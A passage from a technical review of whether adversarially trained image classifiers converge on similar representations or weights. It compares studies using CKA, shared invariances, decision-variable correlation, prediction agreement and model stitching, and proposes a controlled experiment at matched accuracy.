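They then repeated the comparison with adversarially trained networks and found that similarity on inverted images rose with robustness. This led them to propose the modified universality hypothesis, which is that robustness may constrain networks so strongly that robust ones learn similar representations "regardless of exact training conditions (i.e., architecture, random initialization, learning parameters)". The original universality hypothesis also applied to standard networks. The modified version covers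 independent runs of one architecture, since its listed conditions include random initialization, but it applies only to representations, not weights.

Making an architecture more robust also increased its similarity to every other architecture, including standard ones. However, Jones and colleagues call the overlap between robust and standard networks asymmetric and the two kinds of representation "highly entangled".

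*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests a way to interpret this. It proposes that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur within larger, recognisable ones, while others respond to dataset quirks unrelated to robust features. If a robust network's inverted image contains a whole dog's face, it probably also contains the small patterns that a standard network relies on. An image inverted through the standard network might contain only those small patterns, which would be too faint to affect the robust network. Features that respond to dataset quirks would produce no overlap in either direction.

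### Two networks that differ only in their random start

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, by Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the question of independent runs. They trained two standard ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random start, and two robust ones in the same way. For each pair, they measured CKA on ordinary images and scored shared invariance, the degree to which one network ignores the changes that the other ignores.

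To compute this score, they start from an image of random noise and alter it until a reference network m₁ represents it almost exactly like a chosen photograph. They do this for a set of photographs X, which gives a set of altered images X′. If the second network m₂ shares the reference's invariances, it should also represent X and X′ alike. The score, which they call STIR, is the average over k such sets:

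$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),m_2(X')\big).$$

Jones and colleagues compare the two networks with each other on the altered images, while STIR compares the second network with itself on two sets of images. The numbers are therefore not interchangeable, although both depend on whether the features one network uses also affect the other.

The table shows results for 1,000 training images, averaged over five runs. The last column is the share of altered images that both networks gave the same label. When both networks are of the same kind, either can serve as the reference, so the table gives two values.

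| Reference network | Second network | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same label on altered images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 52.1%, 34.7% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 89.1%, 90.1% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% |

The robust pair was slightly less similar than the standard pair on ordinary images, but far more similar on the altered images. The result on ordinary images does not support the idea that adversarial training makes two runs more similar in general.

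That second result has two less interesting possible explanations. One is that the altered images are easier. Engstrom and colleagues found that an image altered to match a photograph inside a robust network also looks like the photograph to a person, so any competent classifier might represent it correctly. Using a robust reference does help a little for this reason, since the standard network gave the same label as a robust reference on 55.5% of images, compared with 14.0% when the roles were reversed. But replacing the standard network with a second robust one raised the figure to about 90%, so the images account for only part of the effect.

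The high scores appeared only when both networks were robust, which suggests that the two respond to similar features. The other explanation is that robust networks respond less to everything. A network that ignored every change to an image would share all the invariances of any reference, so robust networks close to this extreme would also score well with a standard reference. The robust network scored only 0.405 with a standard reference.

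Robust networks share invariances on typical altered images, but an adversary can still find changes that one robust network ignores and another does not. Nanda and colleagues also searched for altered images that the reference network represents much like the original photograph but the second network represents as differently as possible. On these images, every pair scored below 0.1. The two robust networks scored 0.096 and 0.078, barely above the two standard networks at 0.085 and 0.064.

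Jones and colleagues found that robustness raised similarity even to standard networks, but Nanda and colleagues found that the mixed pair scored lower than the standard pair in both directions. The difference might come from the measure, the dataset, or Nanda and colleagues' use of copies of one architecture, which favors the standard pair. One pair of networks in each condition is too few to resolve the discrepancy.

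Nanda and colleagues tested several architectures and found that networks usually share fewer invariances in later layers, but that after adversarial training the later layers share invariances as well. Networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, tended to share more invariances with each other than non-residual networks did. Klabunde and colleagues also cite work by Feather and colleagues (2023) on model metamers, which are images that one network represents like a natural photograph. Other networks of the same architecture can recognise these images at early layers, and adversarial training improves this recognition.

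### Layers inside a robust network

Adversarial training also changes how similar the layers of one network are to each other. Cianfarani and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of layers in Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNets trained on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. In standard networks, the layers formed blocks, and layers within a block were similar to each other but different from the rest of the network. In robust networks, the blocks almost disappeared, and even layers far apart had similar representations.

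The blocks grew fainter as the training budget rose from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Narrowing the network had a similar but smaller effect. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that a larger budget uses up more of the network's capacity, leaving less for specialised layers.

If they are right, robust networks might resemble one another partly because they have less room to differ. The linear example with a very large budget was an extreme case, where every run ended with the same weights because it ignored its input. Robust image classifiers are far from that extreme, but those in this study did lose accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the standard one.

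Cianfarani and colleagues found little similarity between robust and standard networks at any layer, in line with the CKA of 0.536 for Nanda and colleagues' mixed pair. Networks trained against different but related attacks, such as L2 and L-infinity, had similar representations. At small budgets, even networks trained against attacks that look quite different had similarities. Whether a network is trained against an adversary therefore seems to affect its representations more than the exact choice of adversary.

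How similar two robust networks look may also depend on when their training stopped, because most studies compare penultimate layers. Early layers settled within the first few passes through the data, while deeper layers went through very different representations as the network overfitted. The robust CIFAR-10 network ended with 98.2% robust accuracy on its training images but 44.2% on test images.

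### Training without labels

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) extends the claim of universality to other ways of learning. It compares ordinary supervised learning with contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to represent two altered versions of one image alike and different images differently. It also tests a version of contrastive learning that uses labels to treat images of the same class as matches. The networks learned to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

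In standard networks of all three kinds, adversarial images had very different representations from clean ones. After adversarial training, their representations were similar. Ghofrani and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training moves representations towards a "universal set", whatever the learning method.

That conclusion does not follow from the comparison. A network whose representation hardly changes under attack is a robust network, so the result mostly confirms that the training worked. In the cat example, if the adversary's budget is too small to remove either ears or tails, an ear-detecting network and a tail-detecting network will each represent clean and adversarial cats similarly, yet share no features. Evidence for a universal set of features would require comparing a robust contrastive network directly with a robust supervised one.

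### Similarity in the directions that decide the class

CKA counts every large difference between images, whether or not it affects classification. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, measured only the part of a representation that separates two classes. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the penultimate activations for two classes, such as cars and planes, and reduce them to 25 dimensions.
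2. Find the direction that best separates the classes, and record each image's position along it. This position is the decision variable: an image near the middle is hard to classify, and one far to either side is easy.
3. Within each class, correlate the positions in one network with those in another.
4. Correct for noise by splitting each network's units into two halves and dividing the correlation between networks by the correlation between halves of the same network.

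The final score is the average over both classes in every pair. Because step 3 stays within one class, telling cars from planes is not enough for two networks to get a high score. The same cars must also be easy or hard for both.

Qian and colleagues used 3,200 images of objects from eight classes, placed in natural-looking scenes. Nine robust ImageNet networks with different architectures had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other and a much lower correlation with standard networks. Qian and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks converge on a common solution.

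This is strong evidence of similarity on ordinary images, and it does not depend on image inversion or CKA. But robustness might not be the only cause. The nine networks came from a public collection, and Qian and colleagues describe their adversarial training procedures as similar. In the same study, standard networks with similar structures and training also correlated more strongly with each other than with the rest. Comparing networks trained with one recipe at several perturbation budgets, including zero, would show how much robustness itself contributes.

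The study also compared networks with recordings from two macaque monkeys, taken in V4 and IT, areas of the visual cortex that respond to shapes and objects. The monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57. Standard networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average, and robust networks at 0.27. The recordings therefore give no sign that robust networks grow alike by approaching the way animals recognise objects, which small changes to an image do not disturb. Their similarity seems to come from adversarial training or the data, although two monkeys and about 100 neurons from each are a small sample.

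### A test on three datasets

Jones and colleagues used only ImageNet and relied heavily on CKA, so their result might depend on either choice. Klabunde and colleagues tested both possibilities. They compared networks trained on ImageNet1k, ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset) and CIFAR-10. The L2 budgets were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where the largest was 1 because the images are smaller.

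Every comparison paired two architectures trained on the same dataset with the same budget. Klabunde and colleagues computed all four similarity scores on the penultimate layer, for both ordinary and inverted images. They compared each pair twice on inverted images, once with images made from each network. They also tested whether the scores tended to rise with the budget.

| Images | ImageNet1k | ImageNet100 | CIFAR-10 |
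|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | Similarity rises | Similarity rises | Similarity rises |
| Ordinary | Similarity rises | Only Jaccard rises significantly | Only Jaccard rises significantly |

The result for inverted images agrees with Jones and colleagues and extends their finding to two more datasets. It also fits the shared invariances that Nanda and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. On ordinary images, the claim holds only for ImageNet1k. Even there, some measures gave lower absolute similarity than earlier work reported, and the networks' predictions did not converge.

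### Do the measures or the data explain the difference?

The choice of measure seems to explain little. Within any one dataset, the four measures mostly agreed, and on ImageNet1k they all rose with robustness. This is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests, because all four measures are unaffected by the same rotations, reflections, scalings and shifts. Still, a trend caused only by a peculiarity of CKA should not have also appeared in the overlap of nearest neighbours.

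Jaccard similarity is the exception on the two smaller datasets. This may be because CKA and Procrustes respond mainly to large differences between images, and with ten classes the largest differences are between classes. Any two accurate networks separate the classes, so they can score high on both measures whichever features they use, as the ear and tail units did. Jaccard similarity depends on which images are closest to each image, and most of these probably belong to the same class. Robust networks could therefore be more similar in how they arrange images within a class but no more similar in their overall arrangement.

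The same reasoning might help explain why Nanda and colleagues found a CKA of 0.967 between two standard CIFAR-10 networks, while Klabunde and colleagues report fairly low similarity on that dataset. Nanda and colleagues measured CKA on training images, which standard networks classify almost perfectly and may group tightly by class. They also compared two networks with the same architecture, whereas Klabunde and colleagues compared different architectures.

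The data are a better explanation for the missing trend, but it is unclear which property of the data matters. Image type and resolution cannot explain why the results differ between ImageNet1k and ImageNet100, because ImageNet100 is a subset of ImageNet1k. Similarity scores on ImageNet100 were already high, which left less room for robustness to raise them, but scores on CIFAR-10 were lower, so this does not explain the missing trend there.

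The CIFAR-10 budgets were not obviously too small either. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, an L2 budget of 3 changes each value by 0.008, compared with 0.018 for a budget of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image. By this measure, the adversary was stronger on CIFAR-10.

The number of classes is a more plausible cause. A network that has to tell 1,000 classes apart needs many features, and there may be few sets of robust features that suffice. With ten classes, several smaller sets might be enough, so different architectures could learn different ones. But ImageNet1k also has more training images than the other two datasets. The training recipe could also explain part of the apparent effect of the dataset, because Klabunde and colleagues took their ImageNet1k networks from a collection that Salman and colleagues released in 2020, but trained most of the others themselves. To separate these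 causes, one could train the same architectures with a single recipe on subsets of ImageNet, varying the number of classes while keeping the number of images fixed.

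## Predictions, and what equal accuracy requires

On ImageNet1k, Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks' average agreement on the labels of ordinary photographs fell as the training budget rose, even though their representations became more similar. They also compared the networks' full lists of class probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The probabilities did not converge either, and the scores varied more between pairs at high robustness.

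Agreement on inverted images rose with robustness on both ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10. The two trends are compatible because networks that use different features, such as a cat's ears and its tail, can still give the same label to an ordinary photograph that shows both. Robust networks could therefore share more features than standard ones and still disagree more often.

### Where the disagreement comes from

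A single similarity score for all images could be high even if two networks represented one group of photographs very differently. Klabunde and colleagues checked this on ImageNet1k with the most robust networks, trained with an L2 budget of 3. They measured similarity separately for the photographs that a pair of networks labelled alike and those it labelled differently. By three of their four measures, representations were slightly more similar for the photographs labelled differently. The fourth measure, Jaccard similarity, was lower for these photographs by less than one neighbour out of ten.

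That left the final layer, a linear classifier. Earlier work had found that layers settle roughly in order from first to last, so the classifier may have little time to adjust once its inputs are stable. To test this, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the robust networks' classifiers with new linear layers with random weights and trained these for 30 passes through the standard ImageNet1k training set.

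The new classifiers were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the original ones. But they agreed with each other more than the original classifiers of either robust or standard networks did. The exception was pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the original classifiers had not converged far enough. Another explanation is that the new classifiers had an easier problem. Fitting a linear layer to fixed activations with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in separate local minima. The original classifiers had to learn from adversarial images while the layers below them were still changing. Retraining the classifiers on adversarial images would show whether the type of image matters. Retraining the classifiers of standard networks would show whether the gain in agreement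 depends on robust representations.

### How agreement depends on accuracy

Less accurate networks have more room to disagree. Suppose two ten-class networks each have accuracy a, make their errors independently, and spread them evenly over the nine wrong classes. They agree when both are right or when both choose the same wrong class, so their expected agreement is

$$a^2+\frac{(1-a)^2}{9}.$$

If two ten-class networks make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong classes, their predictions agree on about 81% of inputs when both are 90% accurate and about 38% when both are 60% accurate. The drop comes entirely from the lower accuracy.

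A difference in accuracy also limits how often two networks can make the same prediction. If one network is 90% accurate and another is 60% accurate, the first is right and the second wrong on at least 30% of all images, so they can agree on at most 70%. In general, the maximum agreement is one minus the difference in accuracy.

Assuming that errors are independent underestimates how often networks agree, because some images are hard for every network. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a more realistic baseline in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of standard networks that differed only in their random start or the order of their data, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which the two networks in a pair disagreed, even for networks that got half or more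 of their test images wrong. Agreement between two runs is therefore roughly equal to their accuracy, or somewhat higher.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. If 80% of training runs label an image "dog" and 20% label it "cat", two randomly chosen runs disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the runs are calibrated as a group, 80% of such images are dogs and 20% are cats, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

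| Accuracy of both networks | Agreement if errors are independent | Agreement if disagreement equals error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 81% | 90% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 38% | 60% |

### Does accuracy explain the falling agreement?

In the ImageNet1k comparison, the seven standard networks had an average clean accuracy of 75.6%, and the same designs adversarially trained with a budget of 3 averaged 63.0%. If errors were independent, this drop in accuracy alone would lower average agreement from about 57% to 40%. Under the rule of Jiang and colleagues, agreement would fall from about 76% to 63%. The rule is only a rough guide here, because it comes from copies of one standard architecture and nobody has shown that robust networks are calibrated in the same way. Still, a drop in agreement of 13 to 17 percentage points would not be evidence that the networks had become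 less alike.

Accuracy also varied more among the robust networks. The best and worst standard networks were 8.1 points apart, and the best and worst robust ones 16.6 points. The most unequal robust pair could therefore agree on at most about 83% of inputs, compared with about 92% for the most unequal standard pair.

Klabunde and colleagues considered this objection and found that agreement was well below its highest possible value at every budget, so differences in accuracy had not forced it down. But they also found that agreement rose with robustness relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values. They are cautious about this result because the lowest value assumes that two networks are right on as few of the same images as possible and never choose the same wrong class, which is unlikely. The fall in raw agreement is still weak evidence against convergence, since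 lower accuracy could account for much or all of it.

The retrained classifiers were less accurate than the originals but agreed more, so the original robust networks disagreed more than their accuracy required. The poor ResNet-18 classifier, however, behaved as expected from the arithmetic.

A measure that corrects for accuracy would make the comparison clearer. One candidate is Cohen's κ, which *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) applies to pairs of networks:

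$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

P_o, the raw overlap, is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and P_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, recommends κ because raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy. Suppose κ is 0.5 for two pairs of networks, and that both networks are 90% accurate in the first pair and 60% accurate in the second. P_e is then 0.82 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second, so P_o is 0.91 and 0.76. The raw overlap differs by 15 percentage points, although the tendency to fail on the same images is equally strong in both pairs.

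Fort and colleagues use a simpler correction, dividing the disagreement by the error rate. This works if disagreement is proportional to error, as Jiang and colleagues found. With independent errors and ten classes, however, the ratio is 1.89 at 90% accuracy and 1.56 at 60%, so the less accurate pair looks more alike even though errors are independent in both pairs. κ avoids this problem, but it does not account for which wrong class each network predicts.

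### The gap between leading networks

The difference in accuracy between robust and standard networks is still large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared standard networks with 186 robust ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The table gives percentages for the most robust network in each category, followed by the clean accuracy of the best standard network. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across all the robust networks in the category, each compared with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture.

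| Images and budget | Robust network, clean | Robust network, attacked | Best standard network, clean | Average loss, similar architecture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The newest networks in this comparison date from 2024, and about half the architecture matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compared the leading network for the L2 budget, a WideResNet-70-16, with a standard WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.3% clean accuracy. The robust network appears to lose no clean accuracy in this comparison, but a standard WideResNet-70-16 might be more accurate than the smaller network.

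Standard networks cannot match the accuracy of robust networks under attack. A standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under both CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets. "Equal accuracy" therefore has to mean equal clean accuracy.

Large networks with extra training data come close to meeting the equal-accuracy requirement. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a robust WideResNet-28-10 reaches 93.17% clean and 67.86% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the help of an image generator. Smaller networks without such help fall much further short. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two established methods that give a PreActResNet-18 between 81% and 82% clean accuracy and about 50% robust accuracy. Bunzel reports 93.02% for a ResNet-18 with standard training, a closely related network. An experiment that needs dozens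 of training runs would probably use a network of this size, and would have to close a gap of about 11 points.

### Every way of matching accuracy changes something else

The least intrusive way to match clean accuracy is to train the robust network with a small budget. On ImageNet100, the ResNet-50 that Klabunde and colleagues trained with an L2 budget of 0.25 had 79.28% clean accuracy, compared with 79.00% for the standard network. Under an attack of the same size, accuracy was 73.60% for the robust network and 45.92% for the standard one. DenseNet-161 showed the same pattern, with clean accuracies of 83.24% and 83.30%. But a small budget may constrain a network too little to affect its weights, so a negative result would not rule out an effect at larger budgets.

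Each run's accuracy also needs checking, because the budget doesn't reliably predict it. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in the same study had 81.86% clean accuracy with a budget of 0.25 and 90.30% with a budget of 0.5. Even the standard CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 81.45% to 94.22%.

Another option is to stop standard training early, when clean accuracy matches that of the robust networks, but this compares unfinished networks with finished ones. Ainsworth and colleagues found that their alignment method fails early in training, so standard pairs could have high loss barriers only because their training stopped too soon. This would bias the comparison in favour of adversarial training.

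Extra data can instead raise the robust networks to the standard networks' accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* tested up to 50 million synthetic images. But training on many more images might itself make networks more alike, and giving the standard networks the same images could reopen the accuracy gap. The method also uses the internal representations of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as an additional training signal. If every robust network is trained with the same generator, some of their similarity may come from it.

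Researchers could also weaken the standard networks with fewer training images, incorrect labels or a smaller architecture. Fewer images would probably make independent runs less alike. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, disagreement between the networks rose with their error. Robust networks could then look unusually similar only because the standard ones had too little training data. A smaller architecture changes the number of weights, which makes weight distances harder to compare.

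Finally, one can compare networks without modifying them, using only images that both classify correctly. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) chose 69 ImageNet networks with 79% to 83% accuracy and compared them this way. They altered each image to fool one network and counted how often the change also fooled the other.

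This filter selects easy images, and the selection is stronger for less accurate networks. If errors are independent, two networks at 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of images, while two at 60% are both right on 36%. The filter also discards real differences. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated runs disagree even on correctly classified images, though less than on misclassified ones. Two networks that both classify an image correctly must give it the same label, so their labels agree on every image the filter keeps.

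The score that Hwang and colleagues use can also understate how similar robust networks are. It relies on an attack that nearly always fools the network it targets, and they acknowledge that adversarial training can break this assumption. If an attack fools a robust network on 40% of images, it fools an exact copy on the same 40%, so the pair would score only 40%, while two identical standard networks would score close to 100%.

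### Slightly robust networks

The closest test at nearly equal accuracy compares robust networks with standard ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. They chose 10 target photographs and 990 others, all from different classes. For each budget, they altered each of the 990 photographs once for each target, to bring the ResNet-50's representation of it as close as possible to its representation of the target. No pixel value could change by more than 16/255.

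They then gave the 9,900 altered images to twelve standard networks and measured the cosine similarity between each network's representations of the altered image and the target. A high value means the features the ResNet-50 uses also affect the other network. The table gives the averages for four of the twelve networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer that learned to match images with captions.

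| Standard network | Budget 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.599 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because some networks may already represent unrelated images fairly similarly. Within each row, similarity rises at small budgets and falls again at 3 and 5. At a budget of 0.25, it was higher than at 0 for all twelve networks. A ResNet-50 trained with that budget loses only 1.7 points of clean accuracy in the comparison by Klabunde and colleagues, so a loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the rise.

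Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while standard networks overlap much less with one another. They suggest that similarity falls at larger budgets because the robust network stops using fragile features that standard networks still use. The effect of robustness may therefore depend on the budget, which could help explain why Jones and colleagues found that robustness increased similarity to standard networks and Nanda and colleagues did not.

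The evidence is less direct for two robust networks. Springer and colleagues also made images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a chosen wrong class, and tested them on five other architectures trained with a budget of 3. The more robust the ResNet-50 was, the more often these networks predicted the same wrong class. This is consistent with robust networks sharing features, but the ResNet-50 also became less accurate as its budget rose. The networks in these tests all differed in architecture or training, so the results don't show whether two slightly robust runs of one architecture are more alike than two standard runs.

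### Do robust networks run out of capacity?

Robust networks might look alike because a demanding task leaves them little spare capacity. Cianfarani and colleagues found that increasing the budget and narrowing the network have similar effects on its layers, which gives this explanation some support.

The accuracies in Klabunde and colleagues' study are also consistent with a shortage of capacity. On ImageNet1k, moving from standard training to a budget of 3 lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 13.0 points. The drop was 10.1 points for a version with wider layers and 8.2 for a still wider one. However, the number of weights alone does not determine the drop, since VGG-16 has more than five times as many weights as ResNet-50 and lost 16.9 points.

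A shortage of capacity need not make networks alike. Suppose five robust features are useful. If a network has room for all five, every successful run learns the same ones. If it has room for only three, there are ten possible sets, and two runs that each learn a random set share 1.8 features on average. The shortage produces similar networks only if some features are so much more useful than the rest that every run learns them.

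Results for standard networks also suggest that networks with less capacity can be less similar, at least as measured by the loss barrier between them after alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues could remove this barrier between ResNet-20 networks only after making them many times wider. If robust training acts like a reduction in width, it could raise the barrier.

Adversarial training could make networks more alike in two ways, and varying their width would help distinguish them. If robust networks are alike because they lack capacity, the effect should shrink as they get wider. The effect should persist in networks with plenty of capacity if it arises because training with a perturbation budget removes fragile features.

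### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would use a single architecture, such as ResNet-18, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet100, where adversarial training with small perturbation budgets reduces accuracy only slightly.

1. Train 20 networks in each condition, with a different random start and data order for each. Use the same 20 starts and orders in every condition, so that every standard network has an adversarially trained counterpart.
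2. Include standard training, adversarial training at several budgets, and other regularisers as controls. One control could add random noise of the same length as the adversarial changes, and another could use heavier weight decay.
3. Adjust the conditions until their average clean accuracies are within half a point of each other, and train all the networks to completion.
4. Align every pair within a condition, correct for rescaling, and compute the cosine similarity of the weights in each layer. Do the same for untrained networks as a baseline.
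5. Measure the loss barrier on the straight line between the aligned networks, once on clean images and once on adversarial images made afresh for each network on the line.
6. Repeat everything at several widths, up to 16 times the usual one.

Twenty networks form 190 pairs, but each network appears in 19 of them, so uncertainty should be estimated by treating networks, rather than pairs, as the unit. The barrier on adversarial images is mainly useful for comparing adversarially trained pairs with each other, because standard networks have a high adversarial loss at both ends of the line.

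The basic version is feasible. Klabunde and colleagues report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took at most about two hours on A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. At that rate, training 20 networks at each of two budgets, one after another, would take at most about 80 hours. The width sweep would need far more computation, since a layer with 16 times as many inputs and outputs needs about 256 times as much. The number of runs might therefore have to be smaller for the widest networks.

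For larger budgets, step 3 requires weakening the standard networks, and the result could depend on how this is done. Using two methods that probably err in opposite directions would be safest. Training on fewer images should make standard networks less alike, while heavier weight decay might make them more alike by ruling out some solutions. If pairs of adversarially trained networks were more alike than pairs of standard networks weakened by either method, the matching method would be unlikely to explain the difference.

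| Result at equal clean accuracy | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained pairs have closer aligned weights than standard pairs and all controls, at every width | Adversarial training leads to more similar weights |
| They are closer than standard pairs but no closer than one of the controls | Regularisation in general has this effect |
| They are closer only in narrow networks | Robustness uses up spare capacity |
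| Their barriers are lower but their weights are no closer | Adversarial training flattens the loss |
| They are closer only when accuracy is unmatched | The similarity comes with lower accuracy |
| Neither weights nor barriers differ | Adversarial training has little effect on weight similarity at the budgets tested |

The first result could also arise because the alignment algorithm works better on adversarially trained networks. Running two different algorithms and keeping the better match for each pair of networks would reduce this risk. The last result would be compatible with the evidence from inverted images, since two networks can compute the same features with different weights.

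## What this means for comparing models by their internals

Researchers who work out how one network recognises something would like to reuse the finding on other networks, but how much they can reuse depends on what they found. Suppose the finding comes from a robust classifier A, and B is a second robust classifier of the same design.

| Finding in network A | What must be true of network B | Evidence for robust networks |
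|---|---|---|
| A circuit, described by its weights | Its aligned weights are nearly the same | No direct test |
| A feature, such as a detector for fins | Some combination of its units responds to fins | Fairly strong on inverted images |
| A representation, such as dogs lying close to wolves | It arranges the same images in much the same way | Depends on the dataset |
| A prediction for one photograph | It gives the same label | Weak on ImageNet1k, where raw agreement fell as robustness rose |

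Two networks can share a feature but compute it with different circuits. For example, network A might detect fins from their outline and network B from their texture. Someone who has studied A then knows to look for a fin detector in B, which saves time, but still has to trace how B computes it. The most likely exception is the thresholding filters in the first layers of robust CIFAR networks, because the weights themselves seem to recur across those networks.

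### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Similarity scores compare two sets of activations without asking whether either network could use the other's. Model stitching tests this directly:

1. Cut two trained networks at the same layer. Keep the front of network f and the back of network g.
2. Insert a small layer T between them. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the front's channels plus a constant, with the same weights at every position in the image.
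3. Freeze both halves and train only T.
4. Measure the accuracy of the joined network, g_back(T(f_front(x))).

T has to be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. In a ResNet-18, T has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 adjustable numbers at layers with 64 channels and 262,656 at layers with 512 channels. The whole network has about 11 million.

In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 after each of their eight blocks. One robust network had 84.59% clean accuracy and 56.66% robust accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the other had 80.24% and 52.07%. Different research groups had trained the two robust networks with different methods, so they differed in more than their random initialization. The two standard networks had 90.67% and 93.66% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

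When they trained the stitching layer T on clean images, every combination they tried kept its clean accuracy, wherever they made the cut. The two robust networks together scored between 80.24% and 84.59%, or higher. But joins in the first half of the network destroyed robustness, even between two robust networks. Stitching a robust network to itself did the same, so the loss doesn't show that the two networks were incompatible. A layer trained only on clean images can apparently undo much of a network's robustness.

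They therefore trained T adversarially. The table shows what the joined networks kept when half of the training loss came from adversarial images.

| Front | Back | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Kept | Kept |
| Standard | Standard | Kept for late joins | Close to zero |
| Standard | Robust | Kept | Partly kept for joins in the first few layers, then lost |
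| Robust | Standard | Kept for late joins, partly lost for early ones | Kept for joins in the last few layers |

Training T only on adversarial images gave some misleading scores. When the halves did not fit together, the joined network put most images in one class. With ten equally common classes, this guarantees about 10% accuracy under any attack, even though the network has learned nothing useful.

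Two robust networks can be joined at any block without losing clean or robust accuracy, but a robust network and a standard one generally can't. The main exception is a robust network whose last few layers are replaced with those of a standard network. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to exchange because every classifier has by then grouped its images by class. To test this, they joined CIFAR-10 networks to networks trained on photographs of house numbers. When the join was late, the final layers of a house-number network could classify CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. A successful late join is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same features.

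Joins in the middle of the network are more informative, and there the robust pair kept its robustness while the mixed pairs lost theirs. But earlier studies had already stitched standard networks together with little loss of clean accuracy. Each kind of pair keeps the abilities its members share, so the stitching results are no reason to think that robust pairs are more alike than standard ones. Stitching, like CKA, also reveals little about weights, because T can undo any rotation of a layer.

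### What a successful join can hide

Stitching can succeed between networks that use different features. Suppose the front detects cats' ears and the back takes a signal for cats' tails as input. T can pass the ear signal into the tail channel, and the joined network will classify most photographs of cats correctly.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports a more basic problem with training T on the task. This measure rated some layers as more similar to another layer of the same network than to themselves. The paper proposes that T learns to produce activations that the back of the network never receives in normal use but that happen to give the right labels. It recommends direct matching instead, which trains T to reproduce the activations that the back network's own front would produce for the same image.

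Direct matching can be too strict because it counts errors in channels that the later layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes this objection and, as a compromise, proposes training T so that the back network's later activations, up to the penultimate layer, match their usual values.

The signals for ears and tails rise and fall together on ordinary photographs, so no choice of training goal can separate them. Separating them requires images that show one without the other, as it does with CKA.

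### Can one robust network stand for the rest?

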